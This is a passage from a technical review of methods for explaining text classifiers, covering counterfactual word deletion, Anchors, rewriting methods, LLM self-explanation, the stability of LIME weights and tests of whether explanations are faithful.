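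Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 data sets. Ten recorded behaviour, such as films watched or Facebook pages liked. The other three contained tweets about airlines, tweets about global warming, and newsgroup messages. The researchers trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier on each data set and explained up to 300 decisions per classifier. They allowed at most 30 deletions per explanation, and SEDC could expand at most 50 groups. LIME-C and SHAP-C each used 5,000 altered copies.

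On linear classifiers, SEDC explained an average of 99.0 percent of the decisions, LIME-C 98.5 percent and SHAP-C 97.2 percent. On nonlinear classifiers the averages were 88.5, 91.8 and 89.3 percent. Text was easier than behaviour. All three methods explained every decision on the tweets and about 99 percent or more on the newsgroup messages. They also found sets of the same median size on the text data. The results for the nonlinear text classifiers were:

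| | Airline tweets | Global warming tweets | Newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distinct words per text | 8 | 9 | 63 |
| Median set size, all three methods | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median set size, random deletion | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Median seconds, SEDC | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Median seconds, LIME-C | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.16 |
| Median seconds, SHAP-C | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2.53 |

Each method failed in some cases on the behavioural data. On the nonlinear Facebook classifier, SEDC explained only 70 percent of the decisions, compared with 93 percent for LIME-C. For some nonlinear classifiers, no single deletion changed the score, so SEDC chose at random and reached its limit of 50 expansions. It was also slow when many deletions were needed, taking up to 212 seconds, while the other two methods never took more than 9 seconds.

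SHAP-C explained only 75 to 82 percent of decisions on a fraud data set in which almost every case is legitimate. For cases with more than 12 features, it gave every feature a weight of zero, so it could not rank them. Raising the number of copies to 7,000 solved this. LIME-C sometimes returned larger sets than necessary. On the nonlinear classifier for a dating site, its median set had about four features, compared with two for SEDC.

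Ramon and colleagues favour LIME-C overall because its speed and success rate varied least. For text, their results favour SEDC more, since it was the fastest on all three collections and its word sets were no larger. But they tested only short texts and bag-of-words classifiers. With a large transformer, the number of queries matters more. LIME-C needs about 5,000 queries for any document, while SEDC needs about 600 to find three words in a document of 200 distinct words, and far more if it starts with the wrong word.

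### Words that are enough to keep the label

Anchors looks for a set of words that is enough to keep the label. It explained "This movie is not bad" with a rule about "not" and "bad". A set's precision is the share of altered copies of the text containing those words that get the original label, and an anchor must have a precision of at least 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues build anchors one word at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. They query the classifier only as often as needed to tell good candidates from bad ones. From the anchors they find, they choose the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of altered texts it applies to.

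A word can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient for it. In the "rave" review, "moving" alone is not enough, because the label also depends on "superb" or "wonderful". "Moving" and "superb" together are enough, since they bring the score to 1.0 without any other words.

Decisions close to the threshold tend to have small counterfactual sets and long anchors, because almost any change can reverse them. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded characteristics. The reverse tends to hold for decisions far from the threshold.

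The Anchors software differs from the published method. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) report that by default the software replaces words with the placeholder "UNK" rather than with similar words, and looks for the shortest anchor. Each word outside the anchor has a 50% chance of being replaced. They prove that an idealised version, which checks every possible anchor, never selects an anchor containing a word that the classifier ignores.

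The software treats each occurrence of a word separately, so repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) uses a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains both "very" and "good". When "very" occurs four times, the software deletes all four from 1 in 16 copies. The precision of "good" alone is then 0.94, just too low, so the anchor must include "very". With a fifth "very", the precision rises to 0.97 and "very" drops out of the explanation. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so repetition doesn't affect its weights for this classifier.

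Lopardo and Garreau also tried a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", while LIME gave weight to all three, with the most on "good". A reader of the anchor would not learn that the classifier also responds to "not bad".

The numerical comparison used logistic regression, where each word's contribution is known. It measured the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the anchor and the same number of top-contributing words. Anchors averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on film reviews. LIME scored higher and took less time. But the test favours LIME, because a shortest sufficient set need not consist of the words that contribute most.

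### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deletion and placeholders both produce unnatural text. Contrastive text edits change the label by rewriting a few words, so that the result still reads like a sentence. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, CAT (Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text). CAT finds influential words with a gradient-based method, masks them, and uses BERT to generate replacements. It also tries deleting and inserting words. It then scores each version by whether the label changes, how many words differ, how fluent the text is, and how its topics have shifted, and edits the best versions in further rounds.

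In one example, a classifier labelled the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" as science and technology. CAT replaced "file" with "tax", and the label changed to business. According to CAT's output, the replacement also added the topics of entertainment and politics and removed cryptography. These topics come from separate classifiers trained to recognise 42 topics, so they are not direct evidence of how the original classifier works.

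Chemmengath and colleagues tested CAT on 500 texts from each of four data sets, and it changed the label every time. On news headlines, it changed the equivalent of 19 percent of the words, compared with 42 percent for MICE, an earlier rewriting method. They measured fluency by using GPT-2 to compare how predictable the edited and original texts were, with a score of 1 meaning equally predictable. MICE was closer to 1 on the headlines, scoring 1.01 to CAT's 0.90, but CAT was closer on the other three data sets.

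Rewriting can also add evidence that the original lacks. If a biography doesn't mention accounts, deleting words won't make it look like an accountant's, but replacing "patients" with "auditors" might. CAT chooses the foil automatically, while MICE lets the user choose it.

The drawback is that a replacement makes two changes at once. The headline lost "file" and gained "tax", and either could have changed the label. Deleting "file" alone would help to separate their effects. If the label stays the same after that deletion, the replacement shows that "tax" can push a headline towards business, not that "file" kept it in science and technology. CAT can also miss smaller edits, as Chemmengath and colleagues acknowledge.

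### Asking a language model for its own key words

When the classifier is a large language model, it can write a counterfactual text itself. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, tested whether this helps the model identify the words behind its classification. They wanted a method that needs fewer calls to the model than LIME and SHAP, which they estimate need 100 to 1,000 per decision.

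They had GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B label 100 reviews from each of three collections as positive or negative, and compared three procedures:

- Direct: the model gives the label and its most important words in one answer.
- Rewrite first: the model labels the review, edits it slightly to reverse the label, and then names the important words after seeing both versions.
- Revise: the model names the words directly, writes the edited version, and then may change its list.

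If the edited review didn't get the opposite label, Tan and colleagues used the direct answer.

To score a list, they masked the named words and had the same model fill the gaps so as to reverse the review's sentiment. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label then changed. Some of the results were:

| Reviews | Words named | Model | Direct | Rewrite first | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
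| Amazon products | 1 | LLaMA3-70B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Amazon products | 1 | GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Film review sentences | 2 | LLaMA3-70B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Film review sentences | 2 | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Long film reviews | 5 | LLaMA3-70B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Long film reviews | 5 | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Writing the counterfactual first matched or beat the direct answer in every test, but the gains were small. With 100 reviews, a difference of 0.02 is two reviews, and the largest gain in the study was eight reviews.

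Like other rewriting methods, the measure can also credit a word with a label change that its replacement caused. If the model names "long" in "a long film" and then fills the gap with "dreadful", the label may change even though "long" had no effect on the original decision. A high rate therefore shows that the named positions can hold decisive words, not that the original words were decisive. Masking randomly chosen words would show how much of the rate comes from the replacements, but Tan and colleagues report no such baseline.

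## Whether the same text gets the same explanation

LIME-C deletes words in order of their LIME weights. If a second run ranks the words of a review differently, it may return a different counterfactual word set. Explanations can differ in three ways:

- Between runs: the text and settings stay the same, but LIME draws new random copies.
- Between settings: a user changes the bandwidth, the number of copies or another option.
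- Between texts: someone rewords the text without changing its meaning, and the classifier returns the same label.

Using more perturbed copies of the text makes repeated runs agree better, but it doesn't make explanations from two bandwidths agree, because the weights converge to different values for each bandwidth. When a reworded text gets a different explanation, the cause may be the classifier treating the new words differently rather than LIME.

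### Sampling error between runs

LIME estimates each weight from a random sample of altered copies, so every weight has a sampling error. For a long text, the usual regression formula gives its rough size:

standard error of a weight ≈ s × √(c / n)

Here n is the number of copies and s is the typical gap between the classifier's score for a copy and the surrogate's prediction. The constant c is about 6 if all copies count equally and about 8 at the default bandwidth. The 6 comes from how LIME deletes words. Among copies that keep a share u of the words, the presence of any one word has variance u(1 − u), which averages 1/6 over all shares from 0 to 1.

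If s is 0.2, the standard error is about 0.008 for a run with 5,000 copies and 0.026 for one with 500. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same pattern when they explained a small decision tree. The weights varied widely between runs with 50 copies, and with 8,000 they varied less than at the default.

An error of 0.008 hardly matters for a word with a weight of 0.30, but when LIME shows only K words, it can change which words near the cutoff appear. Suppose the fifth and sixth words of a review have limiting weights of 0.050 and 0.045. The difference between their estimates has a standard error of about 0.011, so about one run in three ranks the two words in the wrong order. A five-word list then includes the sixth word instead of the fifth, although neither weight has changed much. Getting the order right in 95 percent of runs would take about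 70,000 copies.

Selecting words one at a time makes this worse, because each choice affects which word fits best next. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, add that the lasso tends to select irrelevant features early. They ran LIME 100 times on one case from a table of breast cancer measurements, with 1,000 copies per run, and kept five of the 30 features each time. Only three features appeared in every run. In another 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the top feature only 61 percent of the time, but they always agreed on which two features ranked highest, so only the order of those two varied.

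The results for text are similar. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier to tell messages about electronics from messages about cryptography, with 92 percent accuracy. They ran LIME 100 times on a message and recorded the three words it selected each time. For one message, the words were always "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another, the selected words, apart from "information", were little guide to the topic. They also explained a classifier for Christianity and atheism, keeping six words per run, and found that the selected words could change between runs.

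Zhang and colleagues treat uninformative words as another source of uncertainty. But a classifier may actually rely on such words, as Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on e-mail headers. The test shows that the selected words can change, but it covers too few messages to show how often they do.

### How many copies guarantee a stable answer

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem about LIME's limiting weights includes a number of copies that is certain to be enough. For a classifier whose scores lie between 0 and 1, it is

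n ≥ 2⁹ × 70⁴ × d⁹ × exp(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the bandwidth. With this many copies, the combined error of all the weights is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − η. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For a text with 30 distinct words, the default bandwidth of 0.25, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95 percent, the factors are:

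| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| 2⁹ × 70⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| d⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹³ |
| exp(10/ν²) | 3.1 × 10⁶⁹ |
| log(8d/η) / ε² | 850 |
| Copies needed for the guarantee | 6 × 10⁹⁵ |

LIME makes 5,000 copies by default, which is too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply. Even with an infinite bandwidth, which reduces the exponential factor to 1, the theorem requires about 2 × 10²⁶ copies.

The theorem greatly overstates the number of copies needed because parts of its proof replace every copy's sample weight with the smallest possible one, which belongs to the empty text and is only 0.0003 at the default bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau also suspect that the dependence on d is too pessimistic. The match between LIME's weights and their predictions was not visibly worse for a review with 52 distinct words than for one with 29. The theorem shows that the weights settle down, but a user who wants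 to know how far they have settled after 5,000 copies has to repeat the run.

### A different bandwidth, a different sign

Repeating the run with the same bandwidth won't show how the bandwidth affects the explanation. In Mardaoui and Garreau's example review, changing the bandwidth reversed the sign of the weight for "came", and the reversal happened not far from the default of 0.25.

The "not good film" example shows how this can happen. Suppose a long review contains "not" and "good", which affect the score as they did in that phrase and don't interact with any other word. A narrow bandwidth gives more weight to copies that keep nearly all the words. Most of those copies contain "not", so "good" lowers their score. The weights below come from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, and the standard errors assume 5,000 copies and a typical gap of 0.2.

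| Bandwidth | Limiting weight of "good" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| very large | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | +0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.023 |

Over a hundred LIME runs at the default bandwidth, "good" would reliably support "positive". At a bandwidth of 0.05, it would oppose "positive" on average, but single runs would sometimes give the wrong sign. Estimates are noisier at a narrow bandwidth because only a few of the copies receive much weight. Both averages would be correct, since they describe the classifier's behaviour over different sets of copies.

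### A different number of copies

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. They used three transformers and three collections of text:

| Texts | Average length in words | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
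| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The number of copies barely affects the values the weights settle on, so most of these differences between explanations must be sampling error, which would also appear between two runs of 5,000 copies each. The similarity between explanations levelled off as the number of copies grew, but for film reviews, small changes in the number still made a large difference below about 4,000 copies.

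Burger and colleagues say the figure for film reviews is low because longer texts need more copies to fit a good surrogate. Another likely reason is that a long review has many words with nearly equal weights, so their ranking changes more easily even if each weight is as precise as in a short text. Burger and colleagues also criticise an earlier study of reworded texts for using only 500 copies, which made LIME look less stable than it is with its default settings.

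### Texts that mean the same

Burger, Chen and Le measured the effect of rewording by comparing explanations of original and reworded texts that received the same label. They also reran LIME on unchanged texts as a baseline. The table shows the share of top words that stayed among the top words, as a range across the three transformers.

| Texts | Top words compared | Same text, new run | Reworded text |
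|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 82–83% | 72–75% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 3 | 76–88% | 67–74% |
| Tweets | 2 | 87–93% | 71–78% |

For film reviews, well over half of the change occurred even without rewording. For tweets, rewording accounted for most of it. Without the baseline, a reader would attribute all of the change to rewording. The researchers also tested 300 tweets that a classifier had labelled as hate speech. In that test, 78 percent of the top two words stayed in place, but the researchers give no baseline for comparison.

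An individual word's importance rank can change a lot. In one patient's description, "joint" was the third most important word for the label "peptic ulcers". Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved it to eleventh place without changing the label.

LIME may still have described the reworded texts correctly, because the probability behind the label and the classifier's reliance on particular words could change even though the label stayed the same. In one tweet, "thinking" rose from fifth place to first after "think" became "thinking". The change added an occurrence of "thinking", and LIME gives all occurrences of a word a single weight, so some increase was to be expected. The reworded texts were also less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, was roughly two to four times that of the originals.

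### How the measure of similarity changes the verdict

A similarity percentage means little without its formula. The Jaccard index divides the number of words two lists share by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. It ignores order, so it stays the same if the first and last words in a list swap places.

Burger, Chen and Le prefer rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more importance to the top of the list. It compares the first word of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on to the full length k. If A_d is the share of words that the two lists have in common at depth d, then

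RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d + pᵏ A_k

where the sum runs from d = 1 to k. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a low value concentrates the score on the first few words. Four changes to a list of four words show the effect:

| Change to the list | Jaccard | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two words trade places | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Last two words trade places | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
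| A new word replaces the first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A new word replaces the last | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Burger, Walter and Le (2024) compared nine similarity measures in a follow-up, *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*. When "vomit" and "lot" were replaced with "puked" and "lots" in one description of heartburn, the similarity between the old and new explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the measure.

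The lowest score came from a measure they call Kendall's tau, but their formula is harsher than the usual one. It counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the last word of a list moves to the top and the others each move down one place, every position differs and the similarity is zero. The usual Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words whose order has reversed. In a list of four words, this move reverses only three of the six pairs.

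Strict matching also penalises synonyms. "Vomit" cannot appear in the explanation of a text that says "puked", so the measure counts it as lost even if "puked" takes its place. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, gave such pairs partial credit based on the similarity of their embeddings. The next table gives the percentage of texts whose explanations fell below 50 percent similarity after rewording, with batches of 50 texts for each measure. The footrule adds up how many places each word has moved.

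| Measure | Tweets, strict | Tweets, partial credit | Symptoms, strict | Symptoms, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position mismatches | 100 | 86 | 100 | 96 |
| Jaccard | 88 | 0 | 98 | 8 |
| Spearman's footrule | 83 | 2 | 92 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 28 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

LIME is unstable on almost every text by the strict Jaccard index, but stable on almost all of them with partial credit. RBO with p = 0.5 changes least because it depends mostly on the top words. Burger and colleagues conclude that earlier findings of instability based on the Jaccard index or the footrule deserve suspicion.

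Partial credit may count too few texts as unstable. It can only raise a similarity score, and the researchers applied it only to texts that the strict measure had counted as unstable, so the count could not rise. Embeddings also give some credit to unrelated words. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, repeated the analysis with a thesaurus, which gives either full credit or none. Averaged over four thresholds, 54 percent of tweets counted as unstable under the strict Jaccard index, 1 percent with the original embeddings, and 34 percent with the thesaurus. Burger considers the choice of word similarity fairly unimportant, which is true for most of the measures but not for the Jaccard index.

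A 50 percent threshold also means different things for different similarity measures. Two six-word lists that share four words have a Jaccard index of exactly 0.5, yet many users would consider them fairly similar. Comparing the score with one from a simple rerun, calculated with the same measure, avoids much of this problem.

### Methods that make LIME more stable

Researchers have proposed several ways to stabilise LIME. These four change different parts of the method:

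| Method | What it changes | What it costs | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Draws more copies until the choice of each feature is clear | Many more queries | Tables, hospital records |
| BayLIME | Combines the copies with prior beliefs about the weights | Someone has to choose the prior | Tables, images |
| OptiLIME | Searches for a suitable bandwidth | Many runs, and possibly a less local explanation | Tables |
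| GLIME | Draws copies more often where they count most | A new sampling rule | Images |

S-LIME adds a statistical test to the lasso. Before the lasso adds each feature, S-LIME compares the best candidate with the second best. If the gap between them is too small to be reliable, it estimates how many copies would make the comparison reliable, draws them and starts again. For example, if 1,000 copies give a test statistic of 0.8 and the threshold is 1.645, it needs 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200 copies. A cap stops the process when two features are almost equally important.

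Zhou and colleagues tried S-LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. For one patient, the Jaccard index between the top five features of two runs averaged 0.26 with ordinary LIME and 1.0 with S-LIME. But ordinary LIME had 1,000 copies and S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the test. The same idea would work with the forward selection that the lime package uses for up to six words. It makes the choice of words more reliable but doesn't address the effect of the bandwidth.

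BayLIME, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2021, puts a prior distribution on the weights. The result for each word is roughly an average of the prior value and LIME's estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. Suppose the prior for "superb" is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and two runs with a standard error of 0.04 give 0.04 and 0.12. BayLIME would return about 0.088 and 0.104, reducing the gap between the runs from 0.08 to 0.016. If the limiting weight is 0.04, however, both answers are too high.

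OptiLIME, from 2020, looks for the bandwidth that gives the most stable explanations while keeping the surrogate's fit at or above a minimum the user sets. Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't improve stability at any given bandwidth. As the example of "good" showed, choosing a different bandwidth may also change the sign of a word's weight.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability on images to tiny sample weights. In their version of LIME, with a kernel width of 0.25, an image with one of its twenty segments removed gets a sample weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with ten removed gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the regression. One version of GLIME draws images in proportion to their sample weights and counts them all equally. Its coefficients approach the same values as LIME's as the number of samples grows, but it needs far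 fewer samples.

Drawing copies more efficiently should save far fewer queries for text than for images, where the saving could be enormous. At the default bandwidth, a copy that has lost half its words still has a sample weight of 0.50. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 5,000 weighted copies of a long text are equivalent to about 3,300 equally weighted ones, so more efficient drawing could save about a third of the queries.

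### Stable and wrong

A method that gave every word a weight of zero would be perfectly stable but useless. A strong enough penalty in LIME's regression has nearly this effect, and BayLIME with a very confident prior returns much the same list whatever the classifier does.

A linear surrogate can be consistently wrong. For "not good film", the equal-weight surrogate wrongly predicts that deleting "good" would lower the score, and drawing more copies makes that prediction more consistent without correcting it.

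Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in artificial data with eight numerical features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and the label in each region depended on a different set of three features. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that the tree used to divide the data, not the three that determined the label there. When they drew samples ten times closer to one of the points, LIME selected the right features for it. More runs at the original distance would only have added support for the wrong features.

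Instability is thus a reason to distrust an explanation, but stability alone is not a reason to believe it.

### Noise in contrastive weights

Subtracting one label's weights from another's removes the effects that the labels share, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. If a is a word's weight for the fact and b is its weight for the foil, then

variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

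If the two weights come from separate runs, their covariance is zero. If each has a standard error of 0.008, the contrastive weight has a standard error of √(0.008² + 0.008²), or about 0.011.

When both weights come from the same copies, the error in their difference depends on whether the surrogates make similar errors. If a third label takes probability from both the fact and the foil in some copies, both surrogates tend to overestimate in those copies, and subtracting cancels part of the error. If the fact and the foil mostly take probability from each other, the surrogates' errors have opposite signs, and subtracting adds them. The next table gives the standard error of the contrastive weight.

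| Correlation between the two labels' errors | One run of 5,000 copies | Two separate runs of 5,000 | One run of 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| −0.5 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| −1 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

For the same number of queries, one shared run is always at least as precise as two separate runs. Each query returns the scores for all the labels, so one run of 10,000 copies takes as many queries as two separate runs of 5,000. Two separate runs can look better when each has as many copies as the shared run, but they then use twice as many queries. A correlation of −1 occurs when the classifier has only two labels. The contrastive weight and its error are then both twice those of the ordinary weight, so the relative precision is the same.

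The noise matters most for words that have similar effects on both labels. In the Leeds biography, "patients" had a weight of +0.10 for "dentist" and +0.12 for "surgeon". If each weight has a standard error of 0.008, both are clearly positive. But if the correlation between them is −0.5, the contrastive weight of −0.02 has a standard error of 0.014 and a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to +0.01. We therefore can't tell from this run whether "patients" counts more towards "dentist" or "surgeon". The sign is clear for "surgery", which has a contrastive weight of −0.10.

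### What to report

Someone who publishes a LIME explanation should give enough information for others to repeat it and to judge its precision:

- The software version, the random seed, the number of copies, the bandwidth, and the method and number of words for feature selection. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Fixing it makes the list reproducible but doesn't make it more accurate.
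- The results of repeated runs with different seeds. The spread of a word's weight across the runs estimates its standard error in a single run.
- An interval for each weight, and the share of runs in which the word made the list. For a contrastive explanation, the interval should be for the difference between the labels, calculated within each run.
- The weights at two or three bandwidths, with a note of any word whose sign changes. Intervals from repeated runs don't include this source of variation.
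- For a comparison of reworded texts, the similarity measure with its settings, and the score that the same measure gives to a simple rerun.

Twenty runs of 5,000 copies need 100,000 queries, which may be too many for a slow or expensive classifier. The bootstrap needs queries for only one run. It draws rows at random, with replacement, from that run's copies and scores, refits the surrogate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting weights estimates the sampling error.

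In the example with limiting weights of 0.050 and 0.045, averaging 20 runs would give each word's weight a 95 percent interval of about ±0.004. The intervals would overlap, and each word would appear in the five-word list in some runs but not others. A report could then list the two words as tied for fifth place.

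## Whether the named words are the ones the classifier used

LIME can name the same five words in twenty runs even though the classifier relied on other words. Reading the list won't reveal this, because a list can look right (be plausible) without naming the words the classifier used (being faithful).

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier, naming the words it used, without seeming plausible to a reader. For the newsgroup classifier that separated atheism from Christianity, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. A list with "God" and "belief" would have looked more plausible but been less faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting" in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were labeled "atheism", so the word was a strong cue in the training data.

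Testing faithfulness requires knowing which words the classifier relied on, and for a transformer nobody has an independent list of them. "Relied on" also has more than one meaning, so in "not good film", −0.10 and +0.15 can both be correct weights for "good". Without such a list, researchers either build classifiers whose important words they know, or delete the words an explanation names and measure how the score changes.

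### Classifiers whose words are known

Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited them so that no prediction used more than ten words. They used LIME to list ten words per review and measured its recall, the share of the words the classifier used that appeared in the list. LIME's recall was above 90 percent for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. A greedy search that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's prediction unchanged.

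Recall doesn't penalise extra words. If a tree used four words, a list with those four plus six irrelevant ones would still score 100 percent. The test also doesn't measure whether the signs and sizes of the weights are right. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME with 15,000 copies per review, three times the package's default, and tuned its settings by cross-validation. This is good evidence that LIME can find the words that a simple classifier uses, but a transformer is much harder to approximate with a linear surrogate.

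### Planted cues

To test explanations of a neural network, researchers can add a word to the training data that gives away the label. If the trained network relies on that word, a faithful explanation should rank it near the top. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test protocol in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* and applied it to four classes of explanation methods, using BERT and an older type of neural network. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple cues, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT.

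The researchers also have to check that the network uses the cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names as cues in film reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and together they appeared in about 0.3 percent of the training set. The researchers trained GPT-2 as a classifier and then swapped the names in roughly 10,000 test reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviews GPT-2 classified correctly.

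| True label | Name tied to "positive" | Original name | Name tied to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. If swapping the name changes a review's label, the name affected that decision, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete. Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect to a few components inside the network. When they transferred only those components' responses from a text with the "negative" actor to a text with a random name, they reproduced 57 percent of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews.

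*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes a language model fine-tuned to respond to planted triggers. It compares LIME, two ways of estimating Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. A method scores higher when it puts more of its weight on the trigger.

| Method | Ordinary version of the model | Deterministic version |
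|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

On the deterministic version, removing one feature at a time scored perfectly, and LIME scored higher than Kernel SHAP and much higher than the gradient method. On the ordinary version, all five methods scored close to zero. LIME may have scored 0.367 because it ranked the trigger too low, or because it gave small weights to many other words, which also lowers the score.

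A trigger that works alone is an easy test for methods that remove one feature at a time, but these methods miss words that can substitute for each other. Planted cues also give the right answer for only one word, so they can't show whether an explanation weighted the rest of the review correctly.

### Deleting the words an explanation names

Deletion tests need no planted cue, so they work with any classifier. The two standard scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If r is the set of words that an explanation ranks highest, then

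comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without r)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when the label's score falls a lot without the named words. Sufficiency is low when the named words alone nearly reproduce the score, so lower is better. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) averages each measure over several sizes of the named set, from the top 1 percent of the words to the top 50 percent, which avoids having to choose one size.

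Take "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", with a score of 0.63 for "positive". Three explanations might give these invented results:

| Words named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score of those words alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.90 | −0.27 |
| acting | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| superb, thin | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.66 | −0.03 |

Both measures correctly rank "superb" above "acting". But adding "thin" cuts comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.13, even though "thin" affects the score, because it opposes the label and deleting it pushes the score back up. When applied to LIME's output, this test should therefore delete only the supporting words. Sufficiency has a similar problem. "Superb" alone gets the better value, −0.27, but "superb" and "thin" together come much closer to the review's actual score.

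A contrastive explanation needs a test that compares the two labels. Deleting "patients" from the biography lowered the probability of "dentist" by 0.20 but left its two-label share against "surgeon" unchanged. The deletion would have counted as a success on comprehensiveness for "dentist", which measures only the first change.

Both measures also depend on how the classifier responds to fragments of text. El Kacemi and colleagues retrained a classifier with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping, and SHAP's sufficiency worsened. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP may have become less faithful, but the retrained classifier may also have responded differently to a handful of words without context, which would worsen sufficiency even if SHAP named the right words.

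### Judging a deletion method by deletion

If r is a single word, its comprehensiveness is its leave-one-out weight. Leave-one-out deletion therefore always wins a one-word comprehensiveness test, because it picks the word with the highest leave-one-out weight. Such a test can't show whether deletion is a good way to find out what the classifier relied on.

Pham and colleagues showed how much this matters in practice by comparing leave-one-out deletion with the method that uses BERT to fill the gap left by a word. One test deleted the top-ranked words one at a time, up to 20 percent of the text, and another replaced them with BERT's suggestions. The table gives the area under the curve of the classifier's score, where lower is better.

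| Texts | How the test removes words | Leave-one-out deletion | BERT filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Film reviews | replaces them using BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| Sentence pairs | deletes them | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| Sentence pairs | replaces them using BERT | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method scored best on the test that removed words the way that method does. The paper that introduced BERT filling had evaluated it only with the BERT test, and had concluded that it was better.

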